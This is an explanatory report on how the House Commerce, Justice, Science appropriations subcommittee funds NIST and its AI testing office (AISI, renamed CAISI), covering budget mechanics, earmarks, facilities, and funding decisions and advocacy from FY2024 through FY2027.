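# The House Commerce, Justice, Science Appropriations Subcommittee and Funding for AI Safety Work at NIST

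## How the subcommittee funds NIST, and where AI work sits in the budget

The House Appropriations Subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (House CJS) is one of twelve subcommittees that draft the House's annual spending bills. Its bill funds the Commerce and Justice Departments, NASA, the National Science Foundation and several smaller bodies, such as the Legal Services Corporation. For fiscal year (FY) 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, Congress gave these agencies $82.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). About $1.8 billion of that went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the federal office that tests advanced AI models.

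NIST is the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its staff calibrate instruments, produce reference materials that hospitals and factories use to check their results, and develop technical standards in fields such as cybersecurity. The Commerce Department added the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to NIST under President Biden and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, under President Trump. CAISI's staff test commercial AI models for risks such as helping users carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical and biological weapons, and study the leading Chinese models.

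Hal Rogers, a Kentucky Republican, has chaired the subcommittee since Republicans took the House majority in January 2023, which is as long as the AI office has existed. José Serrano, a New York Democrat, was chair from 2019 until he retired at the start of 2021, and Matt Cartwright, a Pennsylvania Democrat, held the post between Serrano and Rogers. Cartwright then served as ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, until he left Congress in January 2025 after losing his seat. Grace Meng of New York replaced him. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* page still lists Rogers as chair and Meng as ranking member.

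### From request to spending plan

The FY2026 bill is the most recent to have gone through every stage. It began in the executive branch, where NIST sends a request to the Commerce Department, the department sends its own to the White House Office of Management and Budget, and the President submits one budget to Congress. The process takes so long that budget years overlap. In June 2026, *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), showed the FY2026 spending plan, the FY2027 bills and the FY2028 request on one timeline.

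The President's budget request has no legal force. The administration requested $67.7 billion for the CJS bill for FY2026, 17.9 percent less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). It sought to cut NIST's funding by $325 million. The subcommittee reviews such requests in hearings, where agency heads defend their figures. It also sets aside a day to hear from other House members and accepts testimony from outside witnesses, so universities, scientific societies and advocacy groups can formally ask for more or less funding.

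Next comes the markup, where members amend a draft bill and vote on it. The subcommittee approved its FY2026 draft on 15 July 2025. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that members set aside the proposed cut and gave NIST $1.28 billion, nearly $123 million more than in FY2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee approved its own bill two days later, 19 to 10, and the full House Appropriations Committee approved the subcommittee's bill on 10 September, 34 to 28. The budget tracker fedbudgetguy lists these dates and votes in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* and shows no floor vote on either bill.

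The fiscal year began on 1 October 2025 without an appropriations law. The government shut down, and Congress then passed a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level. On 5 January 2026, House and Senate negotiators released a compromise that combined the CJS bill with two others. The House passed it on 8 January by 397 to 28, the Senate on 15 January by 82 to 15, and President Trump signed it on 23 January.

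The House committee's bill came to $80.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the Senate committee's to $83.0 billion. The enacted total of $82.6 billion was much closer to the Senate's figure. This suggests that a House mark, the sum a committee proposes, is better understood as an opening position than as a forecast.

After enactment, section 528 of the FY2026 act gave each department 45 days, until 9 March 2026, to send the appropriations committees a signed spending plan. In Gates and Szakal's timeline, the executive branch reviews NIST's plan. The plan matters a good deal for a small office inside a large account, because officials use it to divide a broad sum into budgets for particular programs.

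### What an agency must obey

Congress usually passes two kinds of law before an agency spends anything. An authorization creates a program or caps its funding but provides no money, while an appropriation lets the agency spend a stated sum. For NIST, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee handles authorizations, and the CJS subcommittee handles appropriations. An appropriation can cite an authorization, as in the FY2026 act, where Congress appropriated $385.9 million for NIST construction "as authorized by sections 13 through 15" of the agency's founding statute.

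Appropriators often give an authorized program less than its authorized maximum, or nothing. An agency can also use its general powers and general funds to start work that no statute names, as the Commerce Department did when it created AISI.

Appropriations acts are terse, and most of the detail is in accompanying documents. Each committee issues a report with its bill, and the report's instructions to agencies are called report language. According to an older Congressional Research Service explainer, *Appropriations Bills*, the subcommittee's staff usually write the report at the chair's direction, and members cannot amend it on the floor as they can a bill. When the chambers agree on a final law, their negotiators add a joint explanatory statement with instructions from both chambers.

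The leading case on how far these instructions bind an agency is the Supreme Court's *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). From 1978 to 1985, the Indian Health Service ran a program in the Southwest for Native American children with disabilities. It paid for the program from a lump sum, a single appropriation for all the agency's work. Congress had never specifically authorized the program, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's edition of the case. When the agency closed the program and moved the resources to a national one, some of the families sued. The Court ruled against them, holding that if Congress appropriates a lump sum and writes no limits into the statute, the agency decides how to divide the money, and courts will not review that decision as long as the agency stays within the purposes Congress enacted.

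Lawrence (2024) disputes this reasoning, arguing that the justices invented the tradition of judicial restraint they relied on and that the term "lump-sum appropriation" has no clear meaning. His criticism has not changed the law. If NIST moved money away from CAISI within its main account, a company or advocacy group that objected would probably have no case.

Courts have treated report language in much the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts* explains that the Constitution requires a law to receive a vote in both chambers and presentation to the President, and a committee report gets neither. In one case, Congress funded a review at the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and the explanatory statement told the bureau to report its findings. Plaintiffs sued over what the report had left out and lost because the act itself did not require a report.

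However, Congress can give outside text legal force by referring to it in the statute, and the FY2026 act refers to its explanatory statement. Section 4 gives the statement "the same effect with respect to the allocation of funds" as one from a formal conference committee. That probably doesn't make the statement legally binding, because a federal appeals court held in a 2003 case about the Iran hostages that an actual conference statement lacked the force of law, and section 4 seems to give the FY2026 statement the same status. The Congressional Research Service, though, found no court decision that settles how far incorporation by reference can control an appropriation.

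Other parts of the act control spending much more strictly. The full text, in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), requires NASA to spend on each science purpose "not less than the amount" listed in a table in the explanatory statement. Congress used the same wording for the National Science Foundation's education account. In NIST's main research account, the only table Congress made binding in this way lists projects that its members had requested for outside organizations, so NIST's AI work has no such minimum.

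Congress also restricts how agencies move money after enactment. Section 512 bars transfers to another agency unless an appropriations act permits them. Section 505 covers shifts within an agency's account, called reprogramming. It requires an agency to give both appropriations committees 30 days' notice before it starts or ends a program, reorganizes or renames an office, cuts a program by 5 percent, or increases one by more than $500,000 or 5 percent, whichever is less.

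The statute requires only notice, but the negotiators asked for more in the explanatory statement, which appears as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*. They gave the House and Senate committee reports the same weight as their own text, and they told agencies not to reduce any program named in those documents without the committees' prior approval. An agency that gave notice and went ahead over an objection would be defying the committees but would probably not be breaking the law. Few agencies try this, because the same members write the next year's bill.

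In FY2026 the negotiators set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and, within the funds provided, "up to" $10 million for CAISI. NIST would fall short of the first instruction if it spent $54 million, but it could spend nothing on CAISI and still comply with the second. Advocates who want a program to grow therefore have reason to care about this wording. Both phrases appear in the explanatory statement but not in the act's paragraph on NIST research, so even the $55 million minimum depends mainly on NIST's wish to stay on good terms with the committees.

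### Three accounts, and none for CAISI

Congress funds NIST through three accounts. Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) pays for the laboratories and the AI work. Industrial Technology Services supports manufacturers, mostly through a network of advisory centers called the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership. Construction of Research Facilities covers buildings and repairs. The figures below come from Gates and Szakal's budget table.

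| Millions of dollars | FY2025 | FY2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Scientific and Technical Research and Services** | 857.2 | 1,249.2 |
| Laboratory funding | 857.2 | 843.9 |
| Earmarks | 0.0 | 405.3 |
| **Industrial Technology Services** | 212.0 | 212.0 |
| **Construction of Research Facilities** | 87.8 | 385.9 |
| Maintenance and major repairs | 87.8 | 128.0 |
| Earmarks | 0.0 | 257.9 |
| **NIST total** | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 |
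| **NIST total without earmarks** | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 |

CAISI has no line in this table because it has no account of its own. Its money comes from NIST's laboratory funding, which also pays for work on atomic clocks, building materials and forensic science. The STRS paragraph of the FY2026 act provides $1,249,239,000 "for necessary expenses" and sets a few conditions, such as a $5,000 limit on official receptions, but does not mention artificial intelligence. By contrast, the statute specifies $175 million for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, so a President who wants to end it has to persuade Congress to remove the line.

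Because CAISI has no account of its own, NIST's leaders can move laboratory funds into or out of the center without a new law, provided they notify the committees. STRS money stays available until NIST spends it, so funds left unused in a slow year of hiring do not go back to the Treasury.

### Earmarks and the missing increase

Funding for STRS, NIST's research account, grew by $392.0 million in FY2026, or about 46 percent. But $405.3 million of the new total consisted of earmarks, sums that members of Congress direct to named projects outside the agency, which the House calls community project funding and the Senate calls congressionally directed spending. Excluding earmarks, laboratory funding fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, a cut of $13.3 million or about 1.6 percent.

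The same correction applies to the whole agency. Earmarks accounted for $663.2 million of the $690.1 million increase in NIST's total. The other $26.9 million combines a $40.2 million increase for repairs with a $13.3 million cut to the laboratories. For this reason the American Institute of Physics' budget tracker, *FY2026 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025), excludes earmarks unless otherwise noted.

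It is less clear whether earmarks take money from research or come on top of it. The best evidence that they come on top is from FY2025, when Congress passed no regular CJS bill and funded agencies through a full-year continuing resolution without earmarks. The Congressional Research Service found that STRS lost $223 million and the construction account $80 million, the same amounts that earmarks had taken up in FY2024. The laboratories gained nothing, though some of that money might have gone back to research if the two had been competing directly.

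Still, a continuing resolution mostly copies the previous year's figures, so it is weak evidence of how appropriators make choices. In an ordinary year, the subcommittee has a fixed total for its entire bill, so funding projects in members' districts leaves less for everything else. The House's FY2027 draft appears to reflect this tradeoff. Gates and Szakal's table shows exactly $1,000.0 million for STRS, of which $274.6 million is for earmarks. That leaves $725.4 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the $729.2 million in a presidential request that the subcommittee's members had generally treated as too low. The round total suggests that the drafters may have set the size of the account first and left the laboratories with the remainder.

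The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advises the government, published *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* in 2023. In it, a National Academies committee of experts urged NIST and the Commerce Department to prevent the "diversion" of construction funds to organizations outside NIST.

Earmarks seem to displace other spending in the CJS bill as a whole, but NIST's laboratories would not necessarily have received the $405.3 million otherwise. The subcommittee could as easily have spent it on NASA or on grants to police departments. Earmarks also place a smaller, direct burden on NIST, which has to oversee the projects. The negotiators told the agency to do so as carefully as it would with any other external partner, and NIST now runs a Congressionally Identified Project Program (CIPP) under the same associate director who oversees the laboratories.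 The act lets NIST keep up to 1 percent of the construction earmarks for administration, but the STRS paragraph has no similar allowance.

### The state of the buildings

NIST works mainly on two campuses, in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado, and many of the buildings date from the 1950s and 1960s. The National Academies committee found that 63 percent of the research facilities failed the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition. Staff told the committee that building faults reduced their productivity by 10 to 40 percent, typically by about 20 percent. *Deficient Facilities Adversely Affect National Institute of Standards and Technology's Mission* (Blatt, 2023) describes a power failure that ruined a $6 million electron microscope and a flood that damaged a balance that had helped scientists redefine the kilogram.

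The committee endorsed a draft recovery plan to spend $300 million to $400 million a year for 12 years on new construction and major renovation, and another $120 million to $150 million a year to keep the existing buildings from getting worse. *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump* (McKenzie, 2026) puts the combined need at around $500 million a year for at least 12 years.

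Congress has provided far less. NIST received $87.8 million for maintenance and major repairs in FY2025 and $128.0 million in FY2026. The FY2026 amount falls within the range for halting decline, at least in 2022 prices, but neither year's law funded construction and major renovation on NIST's own campuses. In FY2026 Congress gave $257.9 million, about twice NIST's repair funding, to earmarked construction projects elsewhere. The FY2027 request includes $87.8 million for maintenance and major repairs, but $53.8 million of that would cover annual operating costs, leaving about $34 million for items such as elevators, roofs and ventilation.

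This probably does not hold back AI testing in particular. Blatt and the National Academies committee mostly describe cases from laboratories that need steady temperature, low vibration or clean air, such as those working on quantum devices, microscopy and chemical reference samples. Evaluating an AI model takes skilled staff, access to the model and a great deal of computing power. The computers can be in a commercial data center far from Gaithersburg, so poor humidity control in NIST's laboratories would not affect the results.

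CAISI is still exposed to NIST's facilities problems. The National Academies committee reported power cuts about once a month in Boulder, a month-long failure in Gaithersburg, and a maintenance backlog in NIST's computer networks. Shabby buildings also make recruitment harder, which is a problem for an office that competes with AI companies for staff. The most direct link is financial, because NIST pays to operate its buildings partly through an internal charge on research spending. The committee found that NIST had come to rely more heavily on this charge over 20 years. CAISI's budget is part of STRS, so a higher charge would leave it less money for evaluators and computing time.

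## The AI Safety Institute's funding, from its forerunners to the 2025 stopgap

NIST was testing AI products long before it had an AI Safety Institute. Governments, companies and universities use its Facial Recognition Vendor Test to check how well their face-matching software works. The work closest to the institute's was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems.

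Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which it passed as part of the FY2021 defense authorization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence*. The provision, now in the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years from 1 January 2021 to develop ways to assess whether AI systems are trustworthy and reduce their risks, along with common definitions of terms such as explainability. The provision authorized the work but provided no money, so NIST depended on the CJS subcommittee to fund it.

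The subcommittee was also giving NIST instructions on AI by then. NIST's report to Congress on AI standards cites the House committee's FY2021 report, which dates from Serrano's time as chair. Committees often carry such language forward from one year to the next, sometimes with little updating. NIST published its AI risk framework in January 2023, but that summer the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 118-62* still directed it to "continue the multi-stakeholder process of developing a framework" for AI risks. The House committee instead congratulated NIST on finishing the framework.

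Cartwright chaired the subcommittee for the FY2022 and FY2023 bills. The FY2023 law, which Congress passed in December 2022 while Democrats controlled both chambers, gave NIST's laboratories $890.5 million, and they have received less in every year since. Cartwright shares credit for the law with the Senate and the White House, which also negotiated it. In the FY2024 bill, the new Republican majority under Rogers told NIST to continue the AI recommendations in the FY2023 law.

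### The first $10 million

According to NIST, Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute in November 2023, shortly after President Biden signed an executive order that gave the agency many AI tasks. By then, FY2024 had begun and both appropriations committees had written their bills, neither of which set aside money for the institute.

The House bill was $23.8 billion below the previous year's level. In the House Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Materials for the Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, the majority proposed to end more than 70 programs and offices and to freeze or reduce more than 40 accounts. The bill proposed $1,476.9 million for NIST, a cut of $150.3 million, but raised the agency's research account, STRS, by $66.9 million and set aside "no less than $15,000,000" for AI research and measurement.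 Nearly all of the savings came from construction, where the bill implied a cut of about $242 million.

The Democratic-led Senate committee offered NIST slightly less, $1,447.8 million. Its research figure, $1,021.3 million, was almost the same as the Republican House's, but its AI instruction was a weaker commitment. The senators provided "up to the fiscal year 2023 enacted level to expand" NIST's AI work, asking the agency to do more while capping the money at what it already had.

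Congress finished the FY2024 law in March 2024 and gave NIST $1,460.0 million, down $167.3 million, or 10.3 percent. More than half of the decline was in earmarks for outside projects, though advocates often quoted the overall 10 percent figure afterward. The table uses figures from a June 2024 presentation by Szakal, then acting director of NIST's Program Coordination Office.

| Millions of dollars | FY2023 | FY2024 | Change |
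|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Laboratory funding | 890.5 | 857.2 | −33.3 |
| NIST's own construction and repairs | 130.0 | 87.8 | −42.2 |
| Industrial Technology Services | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0.0 |
| Earmarks in the research account | 62.5 | 222.8 | +160.3 |
| Earmarks in the construction account | 332.3 | 80.2 | −252.1 |
| **NIST total** | **1,627.3** | **1,460.0** | **−167.3** |

Excluding earmarks, NIST's funding fell by $75.5 million, or about 6 percent. Funding for the laboratories, which would have to support the institute, fell by 3.7 percent. STRS as a whole grew by $127 million, to more than either chamber had proposed, so the year would have looked generous for research to anyone who saw only the account total.

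Congress allowed NIST to spend "up to" $10 million of the $857.2 million on the institute but provided no new money, so NIST described the $10 million as a reprogramming of its base funds. If NIST spent the full amount, the rest of the laboratories would have $43.3 million less than the year before, a cut of almost 5 percent before inflation.

NIST had little choice about where to cut. Following the law and its explanatory statement, it planned to hold 16 other areas at their FY2023 levels, including quantum science, cybersecurity, forensic science and research on pyrrhotite, a mineral that can make concrete crumble. In May 2024, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a congressional hearing that the year's cuts had led to a hiring freeze and the departure of students and postdoctoral researchers who worked on electric vehicle, clinical and biological standards (Axios, *House GOP budget proposals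 fall short for tech agencies*, 2024). She did not blame the institute for those losses, but it was drawing on the same shrinking budget.

### The FY2025 request and the House's answer

Two days after the FY2024 law took effect, the Biden administration published its FY2025 request. NIST asked for an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, nearly five times the institute's funding ceiling. The increase was part of a plan to raise laboratory funding to $975.0 million.

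Other sources gave different figures for the same request. The White House described $65 million for AI across the Commerce Department. The trade newsletter WTTL, in *FY 25 Budget Requests Released*, put the department's new AI spending at $76 million and the institute's share at $50 million. The $50 million is probably rounded from NIST's $47.7 million, which covered technical guidance, standards development and help for organizations that wanted to measure their own AI risks, as well as the institute.

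Raimondo's department argued that the government needed a place to develop the science of testing AI. NIST planned to build testing infrastructure and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing systems). The White House said in the President's budget that the institute would put the risk management framework into practice with tools for evaluating and mitigating "dangerous capabilities". The institute also planned to work on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and on methods for labeling AI-generated content.

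Locascio made a more practical argument at the May hearing. She said that NIST was on schedule to meet the executive order's deadlines but that continuing would be "very, very tough" without additional money for the institute. This was perhaps the administration's most persuasive point, because NIST had taken on new duties in the same year that its laboratories lost funding. But if NIST was meeting its deadlines on existing funds, an appropriator could reasonably ask why it needed almost $48 million more.

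In its FY2025 report, issued in July 2024, the House Appropriations Committee (2024) proposed $1,415.0 million for NIST, a cut of $45.0 million, or 3 percent. This was about half the cut Axios had reported House Republicans were seeking in May. The research account would get $1,003.0 million, $28.0 million more than the administration requested. That difference probably makes the House proposal look more generous than it was, because the request contained no earmarks and a House research account normally includes some.

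The committee's instructions on AI had changed more than the funding. The $15 million minimum from the previous year's bill was gone, and the committee's paragraphs on NIST's AI work neither named the institute nor gave a sum. The committee supported AI research within NIST's "core mission objectives as authorized" in three provisions of existing law, two of them from the 2020 act that had led to the risk management framework. Elsewhere it allowed "up to the request" for research on critical and emerging technologies. NIST could perhaps have funded some of its AI increase from that allowance, but it was not required to.

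The committee's wording suggested doubt about the institute's legal basis. Raimondo and Harris had announced it relying on NIST's general powers and an executive order. Congress had not passed a law to create it, though members introduced bills to do so. A lawmaker could support AI testing at NIST and still object to funding a permanent new office before the authorizing committees had decided what it should do. The House report is consistent with that position, although the committee did not state it outright.

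The objection was weaker against the institute's work than against the office itself. The 2020 act already told NIST to develop methods for assessing trustworthiness and mitigating risk, which describes much of what the institute's staff did. The House committee's report left the institute out, but it encouraged NIST to continue "evaluation, auditing, and red-teaming" that would help cybersecurity and biosecurity, two of the institute's main subjects.

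House Republicans' public argument against more money was about the size of government. In the FY2024 materials, they wrote that even agencies "with important missions" had to accept reductions because of "the out-of-control growth of the Federal Government". After the final FY2024 deal, the majority said in the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2024 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2024* that it was "right-sizing agencies and programs" and moving money toward fentanyl and competition with China. A person could hold this view and still think AI testing is useful. Under a fixed total, $47.7 million for NIST's AI work would have had to come from elsewhere in the bill, and the subcommittee's majority had other priorities. In FY2024, for example, it had proposed an extra $25 million for NIST's manufacturing advice centers.

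The Senate committee had more to spend, and the bill it sent to the floor on 25 July 2024 totaled $5.2 billion more than the FY2024 level, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2025 Appropriations Bill* (2024). Neither chamber's version became law, so the House and Senate never had to settle their differences over the institute.

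### What the 2025 stopgap did

Congress kept agencies running with two short continuing resolutions, the second lasting until 14 March 2025. By then Donald Trump was President and Republicans controlled both chambers. On 8 March the House Appropriations Committee released a draft stopgap for the rest of the fiscal year. The House passed it 217 to 213 three days later, the Senate passed it 54 to 46, and Trump signed it on 15 March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025* (2025).

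The AI Safety Institute had no budget line of its own, so its funding depended on several provisions of the *Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025* (2025). A program with its own line would usually have received its FY2024 amount again.

Section 1101 set a general rule that accounts would receive their FY2024 amounts on FY2024 terms. Section 1301 made an exception for NIST, setting its research account at $857,159,000, the FY2024 total without earmarks. This left the laboratories' funding unchanged, and Congress dropped the requested increase for AI along with the rest of the administration's proposal.

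The Congressional Research Service explains that neither chamber's FY2025 committee report applied to the stopgap, because Congress issued no explanatory statement with it. The House's wording about authorized AI research therefore had no force, and neither did anything the Senate committee had written about NIST.

It is less clear whether the FY2024 ceiling of $10 million still applied. Section 1105 continued the conditions in the FY2024 acts, but Congress did not say in general terms whether instructions in the accompanying statements would also continue. Section 1111 specifically removed the legal effect of earmarks listed in those statements, so one could infer that the drafters expected the other instructions to keep whatever weight they had before. The question hardly mattered for the institute, because a ceiling did not guarantee it any money.

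The institute's funding depended on the Commerce Department's spending plan. Section 1113 gave the department 45 days, until 29 April, to show the appropriations committees how it would divide its money among programs. According to a June 2025 presentation by Szakal, NIST staff draft a plan, the department and the White House budget office review it, and Congress then approves it. NIST's leaders and their superiors in the Trump administration therefore made the first choice about the institute's share. The appropriations committees could object afterward, but they had not set a figure that NIST had to meet.

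NIST said in that 11 June presentation that it planned to put $10.0 million of its base funds into AI and $8.0 million into quantum science. This was still a plan more than eight months into the fiscal year. The AI money was for research, testing methods, technical guidance and standards, and NIST did not specify how much would go to the institute, which the administration had renamed that month. The $10.0 million matched the old ceiling, which suggests that officials kept the 2024 arrangement.

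NIST's capacity shrank despite level funding. By May 2025 the agency had lost about 420 employees through resignation offers, early retirement, buyouts and cuts to staff on probation. NIST gave that number for the whole agency, so it is hard to say how many the institute lost. Even if it lost nobody, the departures could have affected its work because it depended on staff elsewhere in NIST. The agency was still working out what the losses would mean for its programs.

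### Who lobbied for more

Advocacy groups had campaigned for the institute's budget since the spring of 2024. The Center for AI Policy, a nonpartisan group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, responded to the FY2025 request within a day. Its *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) welcomed the proposed $50 million for the institute and called for more investment. Technology advocacy organizations also sent Congress a joint letter supporting NIST's AI request. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on emerging technology, cites the letter in its *Policy Memo Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025).

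ARI organized another letter in 2025, for the FY2026 bill. About two dozen advocacy organizations, academic institutions and AI companies signed it, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, an ARI press release. The AI companies may have wanted a better-funded office to test their products because they already had to convince customers their models were safe, and a common set of tests could help. The institute also could not license or fine them.

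The signers asked Congress for the full $47.7 million, according to *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025), the copy published by Public Knowledge, another nonprofit. They argued that the money would help prevent people from misusing AI to threaten public safety and national security. They also warned that a budget cut of "over 10 percent", extended through FY2025, was making NIST's AI work harder to sustain.

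The $47.7 million came from the Biden administration's FY2025 request, which Congress had already declined to fund, and the Trump administration was now proposing to cut NIST by $325 million. The 10 percent cut included earmarks that would never have paid for AI testing, so the letter would have been more accurate, though less alarming, if it had cited the 3.7 percent cut to the laboratories. The signers' point that NIST could use only up to $10 million a year for the institute was stronger, because that limit had not changed while the institute's responsibilities grew.

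It is hard to show that this advocacy changed what Congress did. Congress provided the first $10 million before the administration had published the request that the letters supported, so the letters cannot have prompted it. The advocates got no increase for FY2025. Congress later set aside $55 million for NIST's AI research in FY2026, and MacKenzie's press release mentions the coalition letter alongside ARI's praise for that year's bill. But NIST's leaders had asked for more AI money, and House appropriators had set a minimum for AI research in their FY2024 bill, before the institute or the campaign for its budget existed. The letters may have reassured members that companies and universities would support an increase. Showing a larger effect would require evidence from the negotiations, which members and their staff conduct largely in private.

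## Funding for the renamed center in fiscal 2026 and 2027

The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI on 3 June 2025, as Congress was starting work on the FY2026 spending bills. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He said CAISI would promote American AI while checking that commercial systems were secure.

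The office's stated task changed along with its name. The Biden administration had described an institute that would find and reduce dangerous capabilities. In March 2026, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas: spreading AI through the U.S. economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Much of the technical work could carry over, because NIST can use the same test of whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon for either safety or security. The new description probably made the office easier for House Republicans to support. They had left the institute out of their FY2025 instructions on NIST's AI work, but in 2025 they mentioned the center by name and proposed a specific amount of funding for it.

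The table compares the proposals for both years with the FY2026 law. Laboratory figures exclude earmarks. The Senate committee listed all the earmarks in its bill together, so the table has no laboratory figure for its proposal.

| Millions of dollars | NIST total | Laboratories | CAISI |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| FY2026 request | 831.9 | 707.2 | no increase |
| FY2026 House bill | 1,279.8 | 708.4 | up to 10 |
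| FY2026 Senate bill | 1,604.5 | – | 6 |
| **FY2026 law** | **1,847.1** | **843.9** | **up to 10** |
| FY2027 request | 853.9 | 729.2 | 27 |
| FY2027 House bill | 1,299.8 | 725.4 | up to 15 |

### Two sets of instructions for FY2026

The administration gave the center a new mission in June 2025 but did not ask for more money to carry it out. In its FY2026 request, NIST (2025) listed no program increases. It proposed cutting $325 million, with $150 million coming from the laboratories and $175 million from ending the Manufacturing Extension Partnership.

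House appropriators rejected the $325 million cut, but almost all of the money they added to the President's request was for earmarks rather than NIST's own research. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), the report that accompanied H.R. 5342, recommended $980.0 million for NIST's research account. Earmarks made up $271.6 million of that, which would have left $708.4 million for the laboratories, about 17 percent less than in FY2025 and only about $1 million more than the President had requested.

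Within that smaller budget, the committee recommended "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI to assess the national security capabilities of the leading Chinese and American models. It wanted the center to compare the two countries' models, estimate the gap between them, predict what Chinese systems would be able to do next, and look for Chinese attempts to exploit American models. It also asked NIST to report within 90 days on the staff and resources the work would require.

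The same committee told NIST to keep developing voluntary standards and tests for "AI alignment, safety, and risk mitigation" and to highlight the importance of testing models before deployment. (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.) Members who worried mainly about China evidently saw no conflict between that concern and safety research, even though the department had just removed the word "safety" from the office's name.

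The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) provided less money for CAISI, $6 million, but in firmer terms, without the words "up to". The committee told NIST to give priority to testing AI capabilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm", and encouraged it to build the capacity to test the most capable models before release. The committee hoped NIST would be working toward such tests with companies during FY2026. It also wanted evaluations of Chinese models, with regular unclassified reports.

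Both committees wanted CAISI to test American as well as Chinese models and saw value in testing before release. Neither proposed a power to delay a release, so a company could decline a test without breaking any law.

The Senate committee also complained that the Commerce Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation had "failed to provide substantive spending plans" under the FY2025 stopgap, and it responded by limiting their authority to transfer funds. The center's budget depends on a spending plan, and without a usable one from the department, appropriators could hardly check what the center had received in FY2025.

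### The shutdown and the January 2026 law

Neither bill had become law when FY2026 began, and the government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025. NIST suspended much of its work and sent many employees home. Agencies can generally keep using unspent money from earlier years during a shutdown, and NIST had carried over $81.0 million in its research account, so CAISI may not have had to stop completely. NIST did not have a full-year appropriation until 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year.

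In the final agreement, negotiators used the House's ceiling for CAISI instead of the Senate's $6 million. The ceiling applied to money for expanding NIST's AI work through the center, according to the agreement's wording as quoted by the budget news service Federal Budget IQ. The negotiators also kept both committees' reports in force, so the Senate's instructions on catastrophic harm and pre-release testing seem to apply along with the House's instructions on China.

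The $55 million minimum for NIST's AI research was an increase, even though total funding for NIST's laboratories fell. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows its AI funding rising from $51.0 million to $56.0 million. Quantum science gained $28.0 million and biotechnology $16.3 million. Most of the money for these increases came from NIST's basic measurement work, whose funding fell by $56.8 million.

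Advocates and journalists often describe the $10 million as if Congress had granted it to the center. In an April 2026 letter to appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that Congress had appropriated $55 million for AI research "with $10 million allocated" to CAISI. This small error makes the center's budget look guaranteed. In its press release on the law, Americans for Responsible Innovation made a small error in the other direction, describing the $55 million minimum as "up to $55 million", which makes NIST's AI research look less secure than it was.

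The spending plan due in March should have settled how much CAISI would get, but Gates and Szakal reported that NIST's plan was still under executive review in mid-June, more than eight months into the fiscal year. They put the center's existing budget at $11.0 million. This is slightly above the ceiling but does not necessarily violate it, because the negotiators capped only the money for expanding AI work through CAISI, and NIST could presumably add some of its other AI funds.

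In FY2025 NIST committed only $38.2 million of its $51.0 million for AI, about three-quarters. A skeptical appropriator could reasonably argue that NIST would struggle to spend a larger budget. However, 2025 was an unusual year because the appropriation came late and NIST lost many staff. The unspent AI money carried over, and NIST expected to commit $70.0 million in FY2026.

### The administration asks for more

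For FY2027, the administration reversed its position on the center's budget. NIST asked for an additional $16.1 million for CAISI, the only program increase in a request that would cut laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Quantum science would lose $29.5 million compared with the inflation-adjusted FY2026 budget, and basic measurement research $52.9 million. AI's share of laboratory funding would rise from under 7 percent to 10 percent.

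NIST has published two totals for the expanded center. Gates and Szakal gave $28.0 million in June, while the budget submission gives $27 million. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee hearing briefing, helps explain the difference. The $17.0 million increase behind the higher total includes $0.9 million to adjust NIST's entire AI program for inflation. The increase for CAISI itself was $16.1 million, so $27 million is probably the better figure.

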